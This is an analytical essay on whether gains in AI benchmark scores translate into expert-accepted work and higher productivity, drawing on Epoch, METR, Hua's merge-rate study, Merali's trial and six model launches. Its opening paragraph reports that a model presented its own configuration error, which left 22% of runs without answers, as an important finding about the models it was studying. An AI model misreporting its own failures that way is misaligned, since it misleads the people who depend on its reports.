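Many of the failures were errors of judgement. When asked to run a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was studying. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's charts and still produced one too cluttered to read. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. Hong and colleagues warn against reading 65% as two-thirds of the way to automation, because the models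 may have met the easy requirements and missed the hard ones.

Fable 5.1 met the standard on one task, usually producing a basic chart that Epoch would accept on the first try. The researchers dropped that task from the test, which makes the remaining set harder, and Epoch now partly automates it. No model met the standard in Hong's November test either, although Anthropic reported in the same month that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index. The results are compatible because Epoch's test covers a few kinds of work at one research organisation, and an average over a whole category can miss the standard even if some individual drafts are fine.

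High thresholds produce low scores elsewhere too. Surge AI, a company that sells training data, publishes a set of leaderboards called *Benchmarks*. On its tax benchmark, an attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of the marking checklist, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes on 10.8% of attempts. A nearly correct tax return can still be unusable, so this kind of pass rate is probably a better guide to whether experts will accept the work than the average share of the checklist met.

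### Reliability

People also reject work from a model that usually does well but is not reliable. Reliability here means producing a correct result every time, including on slightly different versions of the same task. A test that gives one attempt per question measures the average chance of success instead.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on one try, and with several tries they solved at least one question in every group. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and across the variants, they averaged 85.8%, and the best of them reached 92.4%.

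The researchers built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had failed, so its scores are a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary use. The drop in scores when models must succeed consistently rather than on one try is more informative. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception, where more reasoning time helped far less than it did on text. An office that works from scans and charts can't expect a higher effort setting to solve this.

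Small error rates add up over a long job. If a job has *n* independent steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and any error spoils the result, then the whole job succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. With 20 steps at 98% each, that is 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 82% | 44% | 13% |
| 98% | 90% | 67% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
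| 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 78% |

The assumptions are strict. A model that notices and repairs half of its errors raises its success rate from 98% to 99% per step, and to 82% on a 20-step job. Errors also tend to cluster. If they all fell in the same few jobs, up to 98% of jobs could succeed. Real work lies somewhere between these cases, so a forecaster who has only a per-step score should give a range.

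According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions on AA-AnalystAgent, a test of working with spreadsheets and reports, correctly on all five attempts. Its score on a single attempt would also be 62.5% if it always got the same questions right and the others wrong, but about 91% if every question were equally hard (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.625). A forecaster therefore needs Astra's one-try score to compare it with a rival's.

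When a job has many steps, a small gain on a test can lead to a larger gain in the share of work experts accept. Raising the success rate per step from 98% to 99% adds 15 percentage points to the share of 20-step jobs that come out right.

### How much to discount a level and a gain

How much to discount a score depends on who or what graded it. If code only had to pass automated tests, METR's averages suggest multiplying the score by about 0.6 to compare it with human work, or by 0.4 to estimate the share maintainers would merge at the first attempt. An 80% score would become about 48% by the first measure and 32% by the second. Both estimates are probably too low for current models, because their code has improved since, so a forecaster might use them as the lower end of a range. For the kinds of work in the Remote Labor Index, an AI judge's pass rate for a new model may need to be divided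 by two or three. Scores from blind human comparisons with professional work need no correction for the grader, only for a customer's smaller budget and simpler harness.

The gain from one model to the next should be discounted less than a single model's score, because much of the error affects both models. Suppose the old model scores 70% on a coding benchmark with automated tests and the new one scores 80%. If maintainers always accept 60% of the work that passes, the acceptance rate rises by 6 points. If the acceptance rate is always 24 points below the test score, it rises by the full 10 points. METR's trend implies a rise of about 7 points, but its data aren't enough to distinguish these cases. For software, taking a third off the gain is a sensible default, with a wide range around it.

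When a developer's new model scores much higher than its predecessor, experts should usually accept more of its work too. A lead of a few points over a rival's model is much weaker evidence, as with GPT-5 and Opus 4, so a forecaster should move the probability that the leader wins more acceptances most of the way back to 50%. If an AI judge measured the gain, the forecaster should discount its size more than its direction. On the Remote Labor Index, scores rose about 16 points between the older models and Opus 4.8 when graded by the automated judge, but 5 points when graded by human evaluators.

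Nobody has run a large-scale study like METR's outside software, and the gains from a single release vary widely between fields. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the automation rate on the Remote Labor Index rose by 2 points, while scores on Surge AI's leaderboards rose from 18.3% to 36.5% in finance and from 11.2% to 31.2% in healthcare. A design agency and a hospital should therefore discount the announced gain by different amounts. For a field with no acceptance data, the forecast should range from no gain to somewhat more than the announced gain.

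## Whether people get more done with a higher-scoring model

Even if experts accept more of a new model's work, its users may not get more done, because they may still spend as much time explaining tasks and checking results.

Most research on AI and productivity compares people who have AI with people who don't, which doesn't show what a newer model adds. For example, if an older model and a newer one would each save a budget office ten hours of drafting a week, AI is useful there, but switching to the newer model saves no additional time.

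### Working with AI and without it

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, METR, 2025) reports the best-known trial comparing work done with and without AI. Its 16 participants had contributed to large open-source projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. With AI allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, so they couldn't appear more productive with AI by splitting the same work into more tasks.

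Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed afterwards that AI had made them faster. Screen recordings suggest that with AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, which probably led them to use it where it didn't help. They knew their projects so well that AI had little to add. The projects were old and large, averaging more than a million lines of code. The AI was unreliable and lacked the unwritten knowledge that long-time contributors share. Someone starting a small project or working on unfamiliar code would face fewer of these problems, and the researchers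 warn against generalising to such cases.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reports data on more than 800 tasks from ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, and the new developers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect.

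METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one avoided anything that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. The missing tasks are probably the ones on which AI helps most, so METR thinks the real time saving is larger than the raw figures but can't say by how much.

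*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, by the blogger TFD (2026), reanalysed the data and found a time saving of 6% overall, with 12% on tasks where the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the rest. TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled the ones who gained most. These assumptions, which deliberately lean high, give a saving of about 20%. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says only that recent models cause "material acceleration".

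Developers went from 19% slower with AI to 18% faster, so the ratio of time with AI to time without it fell by 31%, from 1.19 to 0.82. The trials can't separate the effect of better models from that of other changes, because the developers had also moved to agents such as Claude Code, gained months of practice, and started holding back tasks.

Studies that count output have found larger gains. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied Microsoft's introduction of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI early this year. They used the records of colleagues who never tried either one to predict how many code changes the first week's adopters would have merged without the agents. The adopters merged 24% more than predicted (interval 14.5% to 33.7%). The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a drop that could be due to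 chance. In an earlier study of open-source projects that adopted Cursor, the gain had disappeared by the third month.

Microsoft's engineers already had AI in their code editors, so the 24% measures the gain from adding agents. The engineers who adopted agents chose to do so and may have been about to get busier anyway, although the researchers found no effect when they applied the same method to a date in October 2025 when nothing had changed. Merged changes are a rough measure, because an engineer can split one piece of work into several changes. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub.

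Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that engineers who used only Copilot CLI merged 25% more changes in weeks when they used it, while engineers who used only Claude Code merged 11% more in weeks when they used that tool. Their survey of engineers doesn't explain the gap. If the tool, the users or their tasks can make that much difference, the effect of a slightly better model will be hard to detect in a company's output.

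If people get more done with better models, the gains might rise in later studies. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) pooled studies of programming from 2022 to 2025 and found no such trend. The average gain settled at about a third of a standard deviation, and the researchers suggest that the models' ability may not be the main cause. But they tracked a cumulative average, which changes slowly as studies are added. If 30 older studies averaged 0.33 and five new ones averaged 0.6, the pooled figure would rise only to 0.37.

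### The same tasks with thirteen models

Researchers can find out what a better model adds by giving people different models and the same work. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) did this with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. They worked on tasks from their own professions, such as correcting a report on whether a textile company should build a factory in Greece, which took 26 minutes on average. Each participant had either no AI or one of 13 models in a plain chat window. They earned $15 per task, and another $15 if expert graders gave the work at least 5 out of 7.

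AI raised the average grade from 3.3 to 3.9 but cut the average time by only about two minutes out of 27, which chance could explain. Merali also found that each later year of model release was associated with about 8% less time per task. The reduction was about 11% for analysis and writing tasks. It was about 5%, and not statistically significant, for tasks that also needed other software, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. The chat window gave the models almost no tools, so current agents might do better on the tasks that needed other software.

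If newer models cut task time by 8% a year, a model released two months after its predecessor would cut it by about 1.4% (0.92^(1/6) ≈ 0.986), or 22 seconds on a 26-minute task. Hardly any user would notice, and an employer would need a large trial to detect the difference.

Even the 8% may overstate what better models add, because the calculation treats people who had no AI as users of a model from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Suppose every AI model saved 9% of the time. The slower people without AI would still be placed at the start of the timeline, so a line fitted through everyone's times would slope downwards even though newer models were no better than older ones. Among AI users alone, Merali found that a tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model was associated with about 6% less time, but the 95% interval runs from about 16% less time to 6% more.

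On the analysis and writing tasks, Merali also had experts grade the quality of the answers the models gave on their own. The grades rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in training computation, and the best models averaged more than 6. People working with AI averaged about 4.3 regardless of which model they used. They improved weak models' drafts but made strong models' drafts worse. Anyone with one of the best models could usually have earned the bonus by submitting its answer unchanged.

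Merali suggests that people can only improve work that is slightly better than their own. If so, a gain in a model's quality disappears when a less capable person edits the result. But the tasks were short and came from a researcher, and a professional who uses one model every day might learn when to leave its work alone.

Two other studies also found that differences between models shrink when people use them. *ChatBench* (2025) compared the accuracy of people, models, and people using models on the same questions, and found that a large gap between two models could become much smaller once people were involved. The models' scores differed from those of people using them by 21 points on average when the models had to answer with only a letter, and by 10 points when they could answer freely. *The RealHumanEval* (2024) found that programmers completed the most tasks with GPT-3.5 and the fewest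 with the small CodeLlama model, in line with the models' benchmark scores, but that some large benchmark gaps made almost no difference to the programmers. Both studies used models far behind today's.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The most direct test of a recent model came from an unplanned interruption in access. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, but a US export control directive cut off every customer from 12 June until 1 July. Most of its users went back to Opus 4.8, which had scored 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, treated this as a natural experiment because the same people kept working on the same projects and did not choose when they lost the model.

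Hua collected public code changes from GitHub whose descriptions named the Claude model that had helped write them. Claude Code can add the model's name automatically. Hua followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 in the same weeks and never used Fable 5. The outcome was the merge rate, defined as the share of changes that a project accepted within seven days.

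The comparison subtracts the change in other developers' merge rate during the suspension from the change in Fable 5 users' merge rate. If the rate had fallen by 3 points for Fable 5 users and by 1 point for the others, the estimated effect of having Fable 5 would be 2 points. This removes the effect of anything that affected both groups on the same days, such as a holiday. It assumes that the two rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

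The merge rate was 1.4 points higher with access to Fable 5 than without it (interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua also compared the suspension with the weeks before the release. Nobody had Fable 5 in either period, so the difference should be near zero. The estimate was −2.6 points (interval −6.2 to +1.1). Chance can explain that difference, but it is larger than the effect Hua was trying to measure.

The second part of the study is more precise. It covers five upgrades of Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models between April and September 2026. For each upgrade, it compares the changes developers made using the old model in the week before the release to those the same developers made using the new model in the week after.

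| Upgrade | Gain on SWE-Bench Pro (points) | Developers who switched | Change in merge rate (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | 10.9 | 115 | −4.1 | −9.7 to +1.6 |
| Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | 4.9 | 113 | −0.1 | −1.9 to +1.6 |
| Opus 4.8 to 5 | 10.0 | 404 | −0.8 | −2.3 to +0.7 |
| Opus 5 to 5.5 | 10.7 | 458 | −1.7 | −5.9 to +2.6 |
| Sonnet 5 to 5.5 | 18.1 | 118 | −3.5 | −7.8 to +0.9 |
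| All five | – | 1,208 | −0.9 | −1.9 to +0.2 |

None of the upgrades raised the merge rate, and the largest benchmark gain was followed by one of the largest falls. The fall after Opus 4.7 may have had another cause, because Claude Code had a quality problem that week. Developers who kept their old models also had slightly lower merge rates after most of the releases. After Hua subtracted their decline, the change in merge rate for developers who upgraded was −1.1 points, with an interval from −3.1 to +0.9.

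Hua also counted how many changes each developer merged per week, which is closer to what an employer means by output. Developers who switched merged 2.4% more than those who did not (interval −4.9% to +10.2%). The share of changes that failed automated checks stayed about the same (+0.3 points, −1.4 to +2.0). The Fable 5 users did not slow down while the model was suspended. They opened 4.8 changes a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards, counting changes made with or without AI.

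### How much the merge data can rule out

Hua concludes that gains on coding benchmarks did not lead to more finished work, but the data support a narrower conclusion, mostly because of the outcome Hua could measure.

The merge rate had almost no room to rise, which is known as a ceiling effect. In the week before an upgrade, developers who later switched already got 94.5% of their changes merged, and 84% of them got every change merged. Hua also tried outcomes with more room to improve, such as the share of changes merged within an hour, which started at about 77% and didn't change either. Among developers who had at least one unmerged change before the upgrade, the estimate was −1.3 points, but its interval, from −6.9 to +4.3, includes gains large enough to be useful.

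In a sample of 2,019 changes, the author had merged 95% of those that were merged, and 90% had no approval from any other account. Half of the changes were merged within half an hour. The merge rate therefore mostly reflects whether developers wanted to keep what they had made with the model. A new model could write much better code that the maintainers in METR's review study would accept more often, and the developers in Hua's data would still merge it at the same 94% rate. Hua acknowledges that the estimates are too small if the differences between models show up mainly when someone else reviews the work.

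The study doesn't measure time either. If a developer finishes a change in one hour instead of three, the merge rate stays the same, and the weekly count rises only if the developer spends the saved time on more public changes. The interval for the weekly count is also wide. The upgrades came about two months apart, so at Merali's rate of 8% a year, each would bring a gain of roughly 1.4%. Hua's interval includes that gain, zero, and a gain of 10%, which employers would value, so both studies could be right even though their results look contradictory.

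Difficulty is almost as hard to measure, because a small fix and a rewrite of a whole module each count as one change. Changes made with Fable 5 touched about 16% more lines of code than the same developers' other changes, but the interval runs from 9% fewer to 48% more. Hua found no sign that the work got harder after the upgrades, judging by the length of the descriptions, the number of files they mentioned and the share of new features. These are rough measures, and each covers only the first week with the new model.

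The suspension adds other problems. Fable 5 had been out for only three days when it was suspended, so its users had barely tried it. After access returned, they named it in only 27% of their changes, down from 82%, and for the first week Anthropic limited subscribers to using half their weekly allowance on it. The suspension estimate uses only about 7% of what these developers produced, because Hua can't tell which agent, if any, wrote the rest. The estimated gain for each change actually made with Fable 5 is 2.7 points, with an interval that extends up to 8.

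The developers may also have lost less than the SWE-Bench Pro scores suggest. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored only 3.5% higher than Opus 4.8 on Artificial Analysis's broad index when Opus 4.8 answered the requests that Fable 5's safeguards had blocked. Going back to Opus 4.8 was a small step down for anyone whose work resembled that index.

The upgrades are the main evidence because they don't depend on the suspension and involve four times as many developers. But the data come from a single tool and from public projects, mostly the developers' own. Only about 1% of the merged changes made with Claude Code name the model in the description, though these fare about as well as the others. The study is good evidence that developers working largely on their own projects did not keep a noticeably larger share of their AI-written changes after an upgrade. It is much weaker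 evidence about time saved, harder work, or companies where a colleague reviews every change.

### Why a real gain may not appear in output

Some of the reasons lie in the measurements, but a model can also be better without helping its users much. Hua's explanation is that developers mostly hand over work the old model could already do. Hua cites a survey of 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers, who said they mostly gave Claude low-stakes tasks that were easy to check. More than half said they could fully hand over at most 20% of their work.

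A benchmark of hard tasks exaggerates the improvement people will notice if their old model already succeeds at most of their work. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 failed 30.8% of the tasks and Fable 5 failed 20%, so the new model removed about a third of the failures. If the same proportion held for a developer whose old model fails 5 tasks in 100, the new model would remove fewer than two of those failures. The developer's success rate would rise by less than 2 percentage points, compared with about 11 on the benchmark, even if both measurements were accurate.

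Time spent on other parts of the job also limits the gain. Suppose a two-hour task consists of 40 minutes writing code and 80 minutes working out what the client wants, explaining it to the model and reviewing the result. A model that halves the writing time saves 20 minutes, or 17%. A successor that halves it again saves another 10 minutes, which is 10% of what remains. Even a model that wrote the code instantly would leave 80 minutes of work. If a faster model also produces more code to review, the total might not fall. The developers in METR's first trial lost time in a similar way, because the time they saved on writing code went into prompting, waiting and checking.

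A better model shortens the other 80 minutes only if it needs less explanation or makes fewer mistakes for a reviewer to find. Users have to trust it before they stop checking every line, and trust comes from experience. Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for the difference between how much models can do on their own and how much people let them do. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that the longest sessions in which Claude Code worked without interruption grew from under 25 minutes to more than 45 in about three months. The increase was steady across several model releases, whereas better models alone would have caused a jump at each one. Anthropic attributes the growth partly to users' increasing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements. Because Anthropic sells the models, it benefits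 if customers believe they could be using them more.

Users may also gain in ways that nobody counts. Some developers in METR's second trial said that AI changed which tasks they chose, the quality of their code, or how much documentation and testing they added. One Microsoft engineer used Copilot CLI to split a huge test project into five files, a job the engineer said they would never have taken on before. Such work might be very valuable to a company, but it adds very little to a count of merged changes.

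### Hard tasks, lower costs and slow gains

If people give their models mostly easy work, the gains from a new model should go to those who have hard work for it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that new models improve mainly on hard tasks. The researchers, at the UK AI Security Institute, tested three successive models each from Anthropic and OpenAI on software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, and added earlier results on cybersecurity. They gave the models five attempts at each task and much larger computing budgets than usual.

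The researchers divided the improvement between generations into three parts: how many tasks a model could solve at least twice, how reliably it solved those tasks, and how many tokens it needed. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks in this comparison. On cybersecurity, advanced mathematics and command-line work, the gains were concentrated on the harder tasks. Reliability improved on every benchmark except the medical one, and token use fell on four of the six.

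On this evidence, someone whose old model already succeeds at nearly everything they ask of it will gain little, while someone with a backlog of tasks that it failed may gain a lot. However, McFadyen and colleagues measured models working alone, and the new models' advantage was clearest with budgets that few customers would pay for. They also found the smallest increase in solvable tasks on SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark Hua used to compare models, so part of the announced gains there may come from solving the same tasks more consistently.

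Most evidence about people doing hard tasks at work comes from AI developers. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the most challenging tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The models, the product and the staff's skill all changed during those months, and Anthropic's employees are unusually expert users. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* recommends Fable 5 for the hardest 1% of problems, based on a statement from Cursor, an early customer. This is marketing, but if it were literally true, a typical developer would need the new model for one task in a hundred, and the difference would not show up in a merge rate.

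A new model can also do the same work faster or more cheaply. Snorkel AI found that on coding tasks, Fable 5.1's median successful run used 58% fewer output tokens than Opus 5's and took 36% less time, though the company calls this a descriptive comparison, not a controlled test. With 58% fewer tokens, the new model's output costs less unless its price per token is more than 2.4 times as high. A lower cost would matter to a company with a large AI bill even if its staff produced the same amount as before. But the next release, Fable 5.2, cost about twice as much per task as Fable 5.1 in Artificial Analysis's tests.

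The value of the faster runs depends on how people work. Developers in METR's first trial spent 4% of their time waiting for AI, so a 36% cut in waiting would have saved them about 1.4% of their working time. A developer who now gives an agent an hour-long job waits much longer, but may supervise three other agents in the meantime.

Delay is the hardest of these possibilities to test. If users need months to learn which tasks they can safely hand over, comparing the weeks before and after a release will miss most of the gain. The gradual growth in Claude Code's longest sessions is consistent with such a delay, and so is the difference between METR's two trials. But by the time users have adjusted, the developer has usually released another model or two, and nobody can tell which model caused the gain. A forecaster who expects a delayed gain should therefore count it in a forecast of a year's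 progress, because a question about a single launch would close too early to capture it.

Outside software, Merali's trial is almost the only evidence on the effect of a better model, and its tasks took under half an hour. Hua's result may not extend to other kinds of work, because the programmers were already merging 94% of the old model's changes. A design agency with jobs like those in the Remote Labor Index would have had to redo about four out of five of them with Fable 5.1, so it has far more to gain than those programmers did. But nobody has yet measured whether such an agency finishes more projects with Fable 5.2.

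## Earlier launches and earlier benchmarks as reference cases

When nobody has measured what a new model adds, a forecaster can start from what happened after earlier launches. A reference class is a set of earlier cases similar enough to the present one to supply a starting probability. The base rate is the share of those cases in which the event happened, so if test-score gains carried over after six of ten launches, the forecast starts at 60%. The forecaster must define what counts as carrying over before choosing the launches, because anyone who already knows how a launch turned out can easily adjust the definition to fit.

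### A rule for coding launches

Each launch gets one verdict for each of the four steps between a test score and finished work. Each verdict compares the new model with the same developer's earlier model, or with the best rival on sale if no one tested both models. A gain counts as clear if it is at least 5 points on a percentage scale or index, 50 points on an Elo scale (about 57 wins in 100 comparisons), or a doubling of the length of task a model can finish.

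| Step | Held | Partly held | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Two outside testers find a clear gain | One does, or an outside run matches the new model's announced score without rerunning the old model | Two outside testers find no clear gain, and none finds one |
| Work-like tests | Clear gains on at least two tests in a fixed panel, and on at least half of those with scores for both models | Clear gains on fewer tests than that | No clear gain on two or more tests that had room for one |
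| Acceptance | People who need the work accept clearly more of the new model's, without knowing which model did it | Human graders in a test accept clearly more | A study large enough to show a clear gain finds none |
| Output | Users finish more work, or the same work faster, by more than chance explains | Only some users or tasks gain | A study precise enough to detect a useful gain finds none |

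Everything else counts as unknown, including studies too small to settle the question. The panel consists of the Remote Labor Index, GDPval, AutomationBench, Agents' Last Exam, OSWorld and AA-Briefcase. Tests that only the developer can run don't count. Fixing the panel in advance matters because each developer chooses different tests for its launch table.

User reviews don't count either. Every launch gets both praise and complaints, so accepting reviews would mean coding every launch as "partly held".

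### Six launches

| Launch | Compared with | Reproduction | Work-like tests | Acceptance | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Earlier OpenAI models | Partly held | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro | Partly held | Partly held | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.8 | Held | Partly held | Partly held | Unknown |
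| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 | Partly held | Held | Partly held | Unknown |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | Claude Fable 5.1 | Held | Held | Partly held | Unknown |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | GPT-6 Astra | Held | Partly held | Unknown | Unknown |

No launch was shown to fail at any step, partly because showing failure takes a study that would have detected a gain, and hardly anyone runs one. Hua's study of Fable 5 came closest, but its merge rates were already near their ceiling, leaving little room for a gain.

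GPT-5 disappointed many users. According to *GPT-5 failed the hype test*, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked Reddit users whether it wrote better, and so many defended the older GPT-4o that he brought that model back within a day. The same article found GPT-5 stronger in coding, where it topped the most popular leaderboard. Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond score for GPT-5 was within about a point of OpenAI's figure, but its run did not include OpenAI's older models. The tests that resembled practical work came out after the launch and were little help. In the first results from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 passed 1.7% of the projects (four) and the earlier ChatGPT agent passed 1.3% (three).

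Fable 5 did better. Mercor and Snorkel AI both found clear coding gains over Opus 4.8, and its score on the Remote Labor Index nearly doubled. Gains on other tests that resemble practical work were small. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz reports a 42-point Elo lead on Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval and a rise from 15.5% to 17.4% on AutomationBench. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about using AI, called the model "a very real leap", according to Faster, Please!'s *What story is Fable telling about the state of AI?*, while Vals AI put it only about 5% above Opus 4.8 overall.

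GPT-6 Astra's gains over GPT-5.6 Sol varied widely by test, so a forecaster's expectations would have depended on which test they followed. In OpenAI's launch tables, Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, against 18.1% for Sol, and gained 5.7 points on Agents' Last Exam and 6.9 on OSWorld. On the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, scores rose from about 8% to 62.7% in the standard harness, but on Artificial Analysis's broad index they rose only from 60.9 to 61.2.

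Fable 5.2 has the strongest record so far. It gained about nine points on Epoch's index and clearly outscored Fable 5.1 on all four panel tests that have scores for both. Its acceptance verdict is only "partly held" because the Remote Labor Index graders judge work they don't have to use. The same graders also contribute to its verdict on work-like tests, so the two verdicts are not independent.

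No study settles the effect on output in any of the six cases. According to Faster, Please!, Anthropic says its engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. But that figure spans many models, comes from the company selling them, and measures code rather than finished work.

### Claude Opus 4.5 and the programmers who changed their habits

Opus 4.5 came out in a month with many releases. *The November Revolution*, a chapter of a self-published book, argues that those weeks were the real turning point for AI, not February 2026 as many people believe. By its account, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from the low 70s to nearly 80%, and the longest task a model could finish alone grew from about two hours to nearly five. On GDPval, Opus 4.5 matched or beat professionals 59.6% of the time, compared with 53.3% for Gemini 3 Pro and 38.8% for GPT-5,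 according to Fortune (2025).

The best-known account of what this meant for a programmer comes from Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code. Mowshowitz quotes him saying that, some weeks after the release, he realised he had been doing all his coding in a terminal, the text window where Claude Code runs, and uninstalled his code editor. This is better evidence than an opinion because it describes what he did. A review in launch week could not have included it.

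But Cherny works for Anthropic and built the tool he was using, and he told the story seven months later while praising Fable 5. That same month, another Anthropic employee, Nat McAleese, gave the opposite view, saying he had "always felt Opus 4.5 could barely code" and that its successor, Opus 4.6, was "just-about-useful", according to Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power*. Both had a newer model to compare Opus 4.5 with, which may have made it look worse to McAleese. They may also have been doing different work. We can't tell from two employees of one company how common either experience was.

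Outside coding, there was little sign of a turning point. The Center for AI Safety gives an average pass rate of 3.3% on the Remote Labor Index for Opus 4.5 and three other models. The other three scored 2.5%, 2.9% and 4.2%, so Opus 4.5 must have passed about 3.6%, or nine of 240 projects. Sonnet 4.5, released two months earlier, had passed five, a difference that chance could explain.

A forecaster could use Opus 4.5 as an example of a gain that reached some programmers' daily work, but it would be a poor basis for predicting how much a new model would help a design agency or an architect.

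### GPT-6.2 Astra and the team that did not switch

GPT-6.2 Astra is the opposite case, with excellent scores and a poor reception. It tied with Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index and was the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, in its developer's harness. In the standard harness it scored 70.3%, up from 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra. On the robotics test Ember-0 it scored 41%, up from a previous best of 20%.

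Every, a company that publishes reviews of AI products, tried the model on its staff's coding, writing, design and office work. Mowshowitz reports that none of Every's 30 people loved the model and nobody who tried it kept using it. The team called it a step back for writing. The model produced good designs but couldn't vary them, and it stopped too early when asked to build a complete application.

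The team at Every does not generally dislike OpenAI's models. Katie Parrott, who reviewed GPT-6 Astra for the company in September, wrote that it had produced writing, consulting work and designs the team wanted to keep. A colleague mistook the model's draft of the review for hers. The team still preferred Fable 5.1 for complicated applications. The same people judged both Astras on similar work, so their verdict on the newer one is more useful than a stranger's first impression, even though they knew which model they were using.

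People working on hard mathematical problems were more positive about Astra. One said it finished a project they had spent two months on with Opus 5.5. Another found that it could prove things Opus 5.5 could not, and a third said it quickly got further than Fable on logic-heavy problems. Some programmers who disliked talking to Astra had Claude give it instructions instead and said this worked well.

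These reactions fit Mowshowitz's view that the model struggles to work out what users want. A mathematician asks a precise question, and a proof is either right or wrong, but someone who asks for an article or an application leaves the model to guess at many choices. Most benchmarks resemble the mathematician's request, because a task needs a fixed description before anyone can grade it.

Old instructions may also have been part of the trouble. OpenAI's guide for developers warns that GPT-6.2 Astra may suggest a next step and wait for approval when it isn't sure what the user wants, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*. The guide advises telling the model to make reasonable assumptions and keep working. Tom's Guide's *I tested ChatGPT's new GPT-6.2 Astra with one prompt* describes a prompt that happened to do this. It told the model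 not to ask follow-up questions, to make its own design decisions and to test the result, and it produced a family calendar site that the reviewer says she would use. With similar instructions, Every might have complained less about unfinished applications, though old instructions wouldn't explain the complaints about the model's writing.

The verdicts for this launch are "held" for reproduction, "partly held" for work-like tests and unknown for acceptance. The only panel result on work-like tests published for both Astras is a gain of 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, according to IBTimes UK. If the early reactions had come from blind trials, Every's would support "failed" for general office work, and the mathematicians' would support "held" for their own work.

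### How far to trust early reviews

Early reviewers often depend on the developer for access. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, used more than 20 billion tokens of GPT-6 Astra before its release and concluded that the model could do a junior AI engineer's job. The writers admit that they chose Astra for the article because OpenAI had offered the most generous trial limits. Few readers could repeat the trial, since that many tokens would cost a customer at least $20,000 at $1 per million, the lowest price that Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists for Astra.

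First impressions also change with use. When GPT-6 Astra came out, a reviewer at Creator Economy planned to move all their ChatGPT work to it, but ended up using it only for games, strategy and one-off computer tasks because it ignored rules in their saved instructions that GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable had followed. The model itself can change too. One mathematics user told Mowshowitz that GPT-6.2 Astra refused requests at first and became good after an update.

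Enthusiasm on launch day is weak evidence of a model's test scores or its performance in practical work. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra was its most liked post, according to The Algorithmic Bridge, which wondered how the model could live up to that enthusiasm in practice. Techzine praised Astra's 3D work but doubted that the model was a general breakthrough beyond Fable.

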